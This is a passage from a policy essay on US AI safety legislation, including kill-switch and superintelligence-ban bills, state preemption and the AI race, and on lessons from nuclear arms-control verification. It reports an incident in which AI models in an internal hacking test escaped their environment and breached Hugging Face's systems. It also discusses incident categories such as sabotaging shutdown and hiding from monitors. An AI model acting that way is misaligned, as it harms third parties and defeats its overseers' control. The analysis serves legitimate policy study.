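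Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would stop development before any such finding was made. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department was fully staffed and had safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

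The ban depends on a definition that courts may find hard to apply. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people would argue that current models already do. The pause also has no fixed end, so a future Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department's staff.

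### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January they will decide which bills get hearings and votes. But they will need four more senators to end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models, so he might well veto a bill that required approval before release. Any such law would need substantial Republican support unless the president changed his mind.

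The elections also gave several advocates of regulation more influence. House Democrats chose Lieu as their caucus chair, their fourth-highest post in the chamber. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), he wants the Kill Switch Act passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Any bill that hasn't become law by then has to start again. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House. Moran will co-chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction.

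Voters seem to have cared about the issue. In one exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined AI with data centres, and someone worried about electricity bills may have no opinion on testing models for cyberattacks. Democrats also gained six governorships and full control of six more states, so new state laws may arrive before a federal one.

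### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced their bill on 23 July, but they had drafted it before the breach became public. The posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models' involvement, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Whether the bill would cover a similar breach depends on how it defines a covered entity and a covered incident.

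The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines a covered entity as one that operates a covered technology, offers "such technology" to third parties, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. "Such technology" is more sensibly read as all of a company's covered systems together than as the particular model that caused the incident. OpenAI would then be covered, and so would its unreleased models, if they cost enough to develop. On the narrower reading, OpenAI could be exempt, because the models involved in the attack included one it had not released. But that reading would also exempt even a bestselling new model until the following January, by which time its developer might have replaced it, and Congress is unlikely to want that.

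The definition of a covered incident is a bigger obstacle, because it includes only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The breach began in an internal test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had relaxed its models' normal restrictions. DHS could argue that the models left the test when they exploited an unknown flaw, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. The bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's live systems are not a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and that the models were still working on the test when they broke in.

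DHS would also have to show that the breach was one of the four kinds of incident the bill lists: sabotage of a shutdown order, unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment from a monitoring system, or loss of control. Hugging Face reported access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, which is far below that level of damage. Loss of control fits better, since OpenAI wanted its models to practise hacking but not to attack another company. But its definition also excludes structured testing.

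So the posted text probably would not cover the breach, although DHS could argue that it does. OpenAI would still have needed a working kill switch, because that duty applies even without an incident. But it would have had no duty to report the breach, and DHS could not have ordered a shutdown. The lack of a reporting duty made little difference this time, because OpenAI disclosed its models' role eight days after the attack ended, within the bill's 15-day limit.

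Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which incidents the bill covers. But the posted draft lets the agency redefine only which entities and technologies are covered. Congress would have to close the gap itself, for example by covering any test in which a model enters a system whose owner has not agreed to take part.

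The FRONTIER Act looks better suited to such a case. In Trahan's summary, loss of control is a critical safety incident in its own right, and the exception for evaluations appears only in the clause on models that deceive their developers. SB 53, by contrast, counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

### Fixed rules and delegated standards

The main weakness of fixed rules is that a drafting mistake lasts until legislators correct it, as the testing exclusion illustrates. But with fixed rules, developers know in advance what they must do, and an official who dislikes the law can't quietly weaken it.

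Delegation lets specialists set the details and change them as models improve. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and write rules for licensing verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official, so an administration opposed to regulation could choose someone who would require only what developers already do.

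The Senate's duty of care would instead let judges decide what the law requires. They could consider the best current practice without waiting for Congress or an agency. But if they rule only after an accident, developers may not learn what the law required until it is too late to prevent the harm.

Legislators can decide who must report, how quickly, what a supervisor may inspect and how large the fines should be. Choosing tests and pass marks takes technical knowledge, so an agency is better placed to do it. Because the agency may miss any deadline it is given, the statute could also include a default standard that applies until the agency sets a better one. The Kill Switch Act has a similar default for appeals. If DHS doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition fails and the order stands.

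### Regulating before the tests are ready

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and gather evidence for later rules without halting the development of a valuable technology. This approach is sensible while safety measurements are poor. A passing result on a weak test can give the public false confidence, and developers may train their models to pass it. There may also be too few people qualified to run the tests. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* explains that the earlier draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow, and that the final law dropped mandatory audits.

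An auditing industry may not grow without customers, and a legal requirement would create them. Delay is also riskier when models improve quickly. California has until January 2028 to certify its first verifiers, almost 16 months after Newsom signed SB 813. At the recent pace, around ten models could set new records in that time.

The right time to impose a rule depends on what happens if the measurement behind it is wrong. A needless incident report takes up some staff time, so there is little reason to wait before requiring reports, access for evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. A permanent ban based on a bad test could cost billions of dollars and deprive people of a useful product, while wrongly passing a dangerous system could kill people. Until the tests improve, temporary orders like those in the FRONTIER Act are a reasonable compromise, because officials can act on imperfect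 evidence but must justify the orders again to extend them.

Legislators who wait for better tests are also assuming that the tests will catch up with the models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful, because the reasons for their behavior are harder to understand. If she is right, a legislature that waits may face a harder problem than it does now.

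## Where national law stops

A well-drafted law can still fail for reasons outside its text. Another level of government may override it, the companies it covers may shape it, and some developers may be beyond its reach. The government that passed it may also weaken it for fear of falling behind another country.

### Federal law against state law

A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws on the same matter. A federal *floor* lets states be stricter than the federal law but not more lenient, while a *ceiling* also bars them from being stricter. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply under a floor, but under a ceiling developers could take the full 15 days.

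Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's proposals on state AI laws have changed twice. Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would block laws on fewer subjects, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office mentions no end date. On 19 November, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

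| Version | State laws that would give way | State laws that would survive |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Laws on the use or deployment of models; general laws |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws; rules for deployers and users; protections for minors; rules on the state's own purchases |
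| Trahan's November version | Laws less protective than the federal one | Laws more protective than the federal one |

It isn't always obvious which of two laws is more protective. Among frontier developers, California's duty to write a safety framework depends only on revenue, while the FRONTIER Act's also depends on AI spending over three years. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would need a framework only under California's law, because its spending is too low for the federal one. A developer with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would need one only under the federal law, because its revenue is too low for California's. California could keep any stricter provisions if courts compared the laws clause by clause, but it might lose its whole law if they compared each law as a whole.

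The July wording is also unclear about whether it applies to laws already passed. It bars states from imposing "new" obligations, but Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on these questions in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wanted one national standard. He complained about online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they can use to do so. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and displace state laws only where they directly conflict with federal ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected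 to any three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

The disagreement over frontier models is narrower than it sounds. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states. But neither he nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill on safety protocols and incident reports in the meantime.

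According to Biometric Update, the White House says states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but not to remove state laws before the federal law is working. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, one supporter of the FRONTIER Act asked Congress to leave state laws in force until their replacements were ready. The bill would allow 180 days for writing the main rules, so immediate preemption could leave a gap of six months or more.

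Without Congress, the president has less power to override state laws, but he can still pressure states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can preempt a state law on its own authority. But in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's earlier bill. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

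### Who shapes the rules, and who can afford them

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. Aviation offers two examples. From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly between states, and for four decades it admitted no new major airline. Later, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee listed conflicts of interest in this arrangement among the failures it found. An AI regulator could likewise protect established companies from competition and weaken safety checks, since it would depend on a few large developers for expertise.

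The AI industry lobbies against state AI laws. CCIA claims that preempting them would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on its own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two other trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. But the industry has also lost important fights. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it, and Trahan is now rewriting the preemption clause even though the industry wants a single rulebook.

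Capture can also happen without a visible fight, if the law adopts what large companies already do. The FRONTIER Act would require developers' frameworks to incorporate widely accepted industry practices. The White House wants "industry-led standards" and no new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Representative Sam Liccardo says that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This agreement might mean that the measures are sensible, or that they require little of large developers. One way to tell is to ask what a rule would make those companies change. Requiring them to give a licensed verifier unredacted records on demand would change more than requiring them to publish a framework, which some already do.

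Compliance costs can favour large companies even if nobody intends it. If an audit programme costs every covered developer $20 million a year, a company that spends $10 billion on AI over three years would pay about 0.6% of its annual AI spending, while one that spends $1 billion over the same period would pay 6%.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its thresholds spare small companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says that tying coverage to large AI investments lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. This is mostly right, because a start-up that trains no model above 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the bill. State frontier safety laws use the same threshold, so Schruers' warning that conflicting state laws burden small businesses applies less to them than to broader laws on AI products. But the threshold also exempts small companies whose models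 are dangerous.

The bill also has a partial safeguard against captured verifiers. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The reports would expose a problem, but Congress would still have to fix it.

### Foreign companies and models that escape

A country can regulate a foreign company by setting conditions for doing business within its borders. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The FRONTIER Act would cover any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a frontier model, so a Chinese developer selling to Americans couldn't avoid it just by training in China.

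Whether such a company complies depends on what the market is worth. Let *P* be its profit from that market, *C* the cost of complying there, *V* the cost of keeping a separate version for that market, and *W* the cost of applying the same rules worldwide. The company will stay if

*P* > *C* + min(*V*, *W*),

and it will comply worldwide if *W* is less than *V*. With *P* = 100, *C* = 30, *V* = 40 and *W* = 10, the company stays and follows one standard everywhere. If *W* rises to 60, it makes a separate version. If *P* then falls to 60, it leaves, because staying would cost 70.

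A developer can run safety tests on a new model once for all markets, so it may follow one country's testing rules everywhere. Content rules are easier to apply country by country, since a filter can depend on where the user is. Testing rules in a large market such as the EU or the United States can therefore improve testing elsewhere, but a small country that demands costly tests may lose the product.

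Some companies have changed their products to meet national rules, and others have withheld them. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating there, and OpenAI restored it about a month later after adding privacy information and age checks. In 2024 Meta refused to license Llama models that could interpret images to EU-based companies, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Withholding a product protects people in that market from some of its direct risks, but not from a cyberattack or an engineered disease that starts elsewhere.

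A government cannot use market access to regulate a foreign company that keeps its best model for internal use and sells nothing in the country. A law can cover models that domestic companies use internally if its text includes them. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend that use in an emergency. It is less clear whether the AI Kill Switch Act covers unreleased models.

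A regulator can order a company to shut down a service that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall published model weights that people have downloaded. It could still punish people who misuse the model and forbid domestic cloud companies to host it. Neither measure would stop someone abroad from running a copy.

Training abroad is less of a problem when a law applies to a company wherever it operates, or to what it sells in the country, than when the law covers only domestic data centres. A government can also restrict chip exports to places where training would escape its rules, which works while few countries can make advanced chips. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware. They also cite a 2020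 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks), several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects were probably nowhere near the frontier, but they show how many countries would need their own laws to leave no gaps.

### When a government fears a rival

Fear of China already affects American arguments about state law. In November 2025 Trump wrote that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that his December order used the same justification. The White House framework of March 2026 would forbid state laws that conflict with a national strategy of "global AI dominance". A single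 standard need not be weak, but the administration also wants a "minimally burdensome" one.

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The simplest is that it might lose the race, since at most one country can win.

The second danger is war. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and some states might let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. Countries can count missiles, but they can't easily measure a rival's AI, so both sides might expect to win a war. A state might also attack first if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. They still think either country might risk war if the other's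 AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

The third danger is that people lose control of the technology, whichever country is ahead. Developers can't yet be sure that a system has the goals they meant to give it, and a race would leave less time and money to check. It would also encourage secrecy. Even careful developers may disagree about whether a system is safe, and then the least cautious one decides for everybody. If each of five developers had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

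Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could slow down at the critical moment to spend extra time on safety, and could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race gives this view some support, because a larger lead lets the leader take more care. In their full-information case with enmity at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%. But if the effort to get ahead also doubles enmity to 1, the risk returns to 80%.

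Rendall and colleagues raise more practical objections. Aschenbrenner's plan assumes that China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that it would then accept American terms or could be forced to without unacceptable losses. The plan also assumes that the American government would use its lead for safety, but they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States.

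Several American developers are also nearly level with one another, so the United States could use its lead only if the government made them all slow down together. Aschenbrenner's strategy therefore needs the kind of domestic regulation that governments in a race are tempted to weaken.

It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that it is trying to reach superintelligence first, and suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat for their own benefit. But public behaviour is limited evidence of what a secretive government intends, and Chinese developers are already close to the frontier. If China is not racing, the United States has less reason to weaken its rules. If it is, American restraint alone won't make the world safe, but sharing safety research could still help. No country gains when its rival loses control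 of an AI system, so each has a reason to share methods that prevent this.

### What national law can prepare

A country can build much of what a treaty would need before any other country agrees to one. A government can't tell other states how many frontier models its companies are training if it doesn't know. The FRONTIER Act's register, incident reports and yearly audits would supply this information, and its licensed verifiers would gain experience that international inspectors could use. Most of these measures hardly slow development, so a government that fears a rival can still adopt them.

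Countries could also make later agreement easier by using compatible definitions. The EU's compute threshold, for example, is a tenth of the one in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act. A company could report its training compute to authorities on both sides, but a treaty with a single threshold would require at least one side to change its rules.

The FRONTIER Act would still leave gaps for a treaty to fill. Its emergency orders are temporary, so they couldn't enforce a permanent limit on training. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention sharing reports with foreign governments, and it excludes lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. That exclusion may be reasonable in a law about companies, but a rival state would worry about American military AI at least as much as about commercial models and would want a treaty to cover both.

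## How nuclear arms control worked

Nuclear arms control is the main example of governments accepting limits on their own weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sorts the nuclear treaties into three types: those that stop more countries from getting the bomb, those that limit the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and those that ban nuclear tests. Each type needs its own methods of *verification*, which means collecting and assessing evidence that a party is keeping its obligations. The first serious proposal, in 1946, would have required more than any of these treaties, and it failed.

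### Inspection or disarmament first

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. According to his speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world and license and inspect the rest. Baruch argued that this would make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant that anyone else ran would be an obvious violation.

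He also estimated how long a party would need to move from compliance to a prohibited capability, which is now called *breakout*. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Punishment therefore had to be quick, and Baruch wanted to deny the permanent members of the UN Security Council a veto over it.

The main dispute was over whether controls or disarmament should come first. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying all existing stocks within three months, with inspection left for later.

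Either order would have put one side at risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its uranium deposits and factories to outsiders while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans could have kept them by continuing to call the controls inadequate. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb. A better order might not have helped. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

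### A limit that could be checked from afar

Talks on ending nuclear tests began in 1955 and soon stalled over underground explosions, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. In 1958 experts from eight countries designed a network of 170–180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships, with on-site inspections for doubtful cases. But new data from American tests showed that these methods worked less well than the experts had thought. This history comes from the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*.

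The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. They also disagreed about who would inspect and how large an area the inspectors could search. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed leaving underground tests out of the ban. Both sides could already detect tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and within ten days they negotiated a treaty that provided for no inspections.

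The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and Baker finds no clear violation of it or of the later test bans. But the two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The negotiators chose a limit they could easily check, and the resulting agreement did little to slow the development of new weapons.

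### The bargain between those with weapons and those without

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, treats its parties unequally. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only by giving up nuclear weapons. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

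| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states will not give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states to make them |
| II | All other parties will not make or acquire them |
| III | Those other parties accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and nobody may export such material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply |
| IV | All parties may develop peaceful nuclear energy and share in the technology |
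| VI | All parties will negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| X | Any party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty gains access to nuclear technology and some assurance that its neighbours won't build a bomb either. International inspectors verify the promise in Article II not to acquire nuclear weapons. The disarmament promise in Article VI is harder to check because it has no deadline, warhead limit or inspections. The world had roughly 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970, and the total nearly doubled over the next 16 years. The parties still agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely.

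Inspections are also unequal. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states, under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, it checked only particular items.

### How the IAEA looks for missing material

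*Safeguards* are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state first declares what nuclear material it has and where. It also describes the design of each facility, starting as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors compare the description with the building, because an undeclared pipe or door could be used to remove material unseen.

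The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. For each period, the amount unaccounted for is

opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and other removals − measured closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 990 kg. It should have 310 kg left. If it measures only 304 kg, 6 kg is unaccounted for, which could be due to theft or measurement error.

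At large plants that handle nuclear material as powders and liquids, inspectors have trouble telling theft from measurement error. In a hypothetical plant where the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 kg, inspectors who accept a 5% false alarm rate should set the alarm at an apparent loss of about 16.5 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then set it off only about 20% of the time. To catch such a theft 95% of the time at the same false alarm rate, they would have to cut the standard deviation to about 2.4 kg. Reactor fuel is easier to account for because inspectors can count the assemblies.

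Seals and cameras reduce the need to repeat measurements. If the seal on a container is intact and the recordings show that nobody opened it, inspectors can rely on the previous measurement. But a state might tamper with the seals, falsify its records, replace stolen fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another site for the day of the inspection. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists all these methods. Inspectors therefore count items, take samples and compare the results with the accounts, sometimes at short notice.

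The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*). That averages little more than two per facility, so the agency relies heavily on equipment it leaves in place between visits.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how much nuclear material a bomb might take and how quickly a state could use it. The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It defines *conversion time* as how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb.

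| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Metal made of highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

A significant quantity includes an allowance for material lost in manufacturing, so it is more than the minimum needed for a bomb. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

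Detection is timely if it leaves other states a chance to respond before the bomb is ready. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. But the agency's traditional goals allowed one month to detect a diversion of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. For plutonium metal, one month is three or four times the conversion time. The conversion times apply to a state that has already built its secret workshops and tested the rest of the bomb. Such a state could finish the parts before the IAEA noticed, though a less prepared one would take longer.

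If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which are also the five countries the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto either measure. The veto can therefore still protect violators from punishment, which was Baruch's objection to it.

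### Counting and destroying missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to inspect each other. In 1987, after years of pressure, they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The Soviet Union had deployed a new mobile missile, the SS-20, and in 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks in 1983 and returned in 1985, after the first American missiles had arrived.

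The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* describes the treaty's system of checks. Each side first listed the number and location of its missiles, launchers and bases, then updated the figures every six months. Inspectors visited the listed sites between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect to check the starting totals. They later watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed, and they could visit current and former sites at short notice.

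Until they were destroyed, missiles had to stay at listed sites, except during journeys of up to 25 days, which the owner had to report within 48 hours of completion. A satellite photograph of an intermediate-range missile anywhere else would therefore be evidence of a violation, even if the other side did not know how many missiles existed in total. Once destruction was supposed to be complete, a single missile found anywhere would be enough to show a violation.

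The plant at Votkinsk in Russia needed special treatment because it could still lawfully make a longer-range missile with a stage that resembled part of the SS-20. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what came out of the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Utah. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991. These included 654 SS-20s, according to Harahan (2019), in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

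The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, had a harder task because it limited long-range weapons without abolishing them. Each side could have no more than 2,100 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers carrying 9,150 warheads after three years, 1,900 carrying 7,950 after five, and 1,600 carrying 6,000 after seven. Because the cuts came in stages, neither side had to disarm far before seeing whether the other was doing the same, which partly solved the problem that had divided Baruch and Gromyko.

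Satellites can count missile silos and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* therefore assigned a number of warheads to each type of weapon. A new type of missile counted as carrying at least as many warheads as it had released, or simulated releasing, in any test flight. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads. A bomber with other nuclear weapons counted as one, so a hundred bombers carrying 12 nuclear bombs each would count as 100 warheads instead of 1,200. The treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads was partly an accounting convention, which both sides accepted because they could check it.

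START also protected spying from space. It forbade each side to interfere with the other's *national technical means*, meaning its satellites and other remote sensors, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. In their data on arms control agreements, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that banned such interference and seven that banned concealment, all in treaties between two states.

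### What changed, and how much was due to treaties

The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now about 12,000. Nuclear weapons have also spread more slowly than many people feared. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. Four of them (India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea) armed themselves outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before it joined the treaty.

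But it's hard to say how much of this the treaties caused. The end of the Cold War gave Washington and Moscow less reason to keep large arsenals, and in 1991 both presidents announced big cuts in short-range weapons without a treaty. INF and START limited missiles and bombers but did not require anyone to dismantle warheads, so the governments eliminated many of them by choice. They might have chosen differently if neither side could see what the other was doing.

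The same problem affects the NPT. A state that doesn't want a bomb loses little by joining, so a low rate of proliferation among the parties doesn't prove that the treaty restrained them. West Germany and Japan had American protection. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop work on weapons in the 1970s, and suppliers restricted exports of sensitive equipment. But these influences also worked through the treaty. Safeguards let suppliers sell reactors without simply trusting the buyer, and they gave a state that wanted to stay unarmed some evidence about its neighbours.

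The INF Treaty had the clearest effect, because both sides listed their missiles, destroyed them and watched each other do it. Even in this case, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race helps explain why the Soviet Union accepted the treaty and its inspections.

### Breaches and endings

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards, but it secretly worked on enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of the work took place at a complex that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong with it. The secret programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

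The IAEA responded by trying to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their nuclear activities, including uranium mines, and give inspectors wider access. But each state decides whether to accept it.

Inspectors did detect a problem in North Korea, where their measurements in 1992 suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it declared. When the IAEA asked to inspect two more sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that it did not need to give another three months' notice because it had served nearly all of the notice period in 1993. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that the IAEA's Board found North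 Korea in further non-compliance that February and reported it to the Security Council. The Council adopted no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. The parties to the NPT could not agree on a statement about whether the withdrawal was valid.

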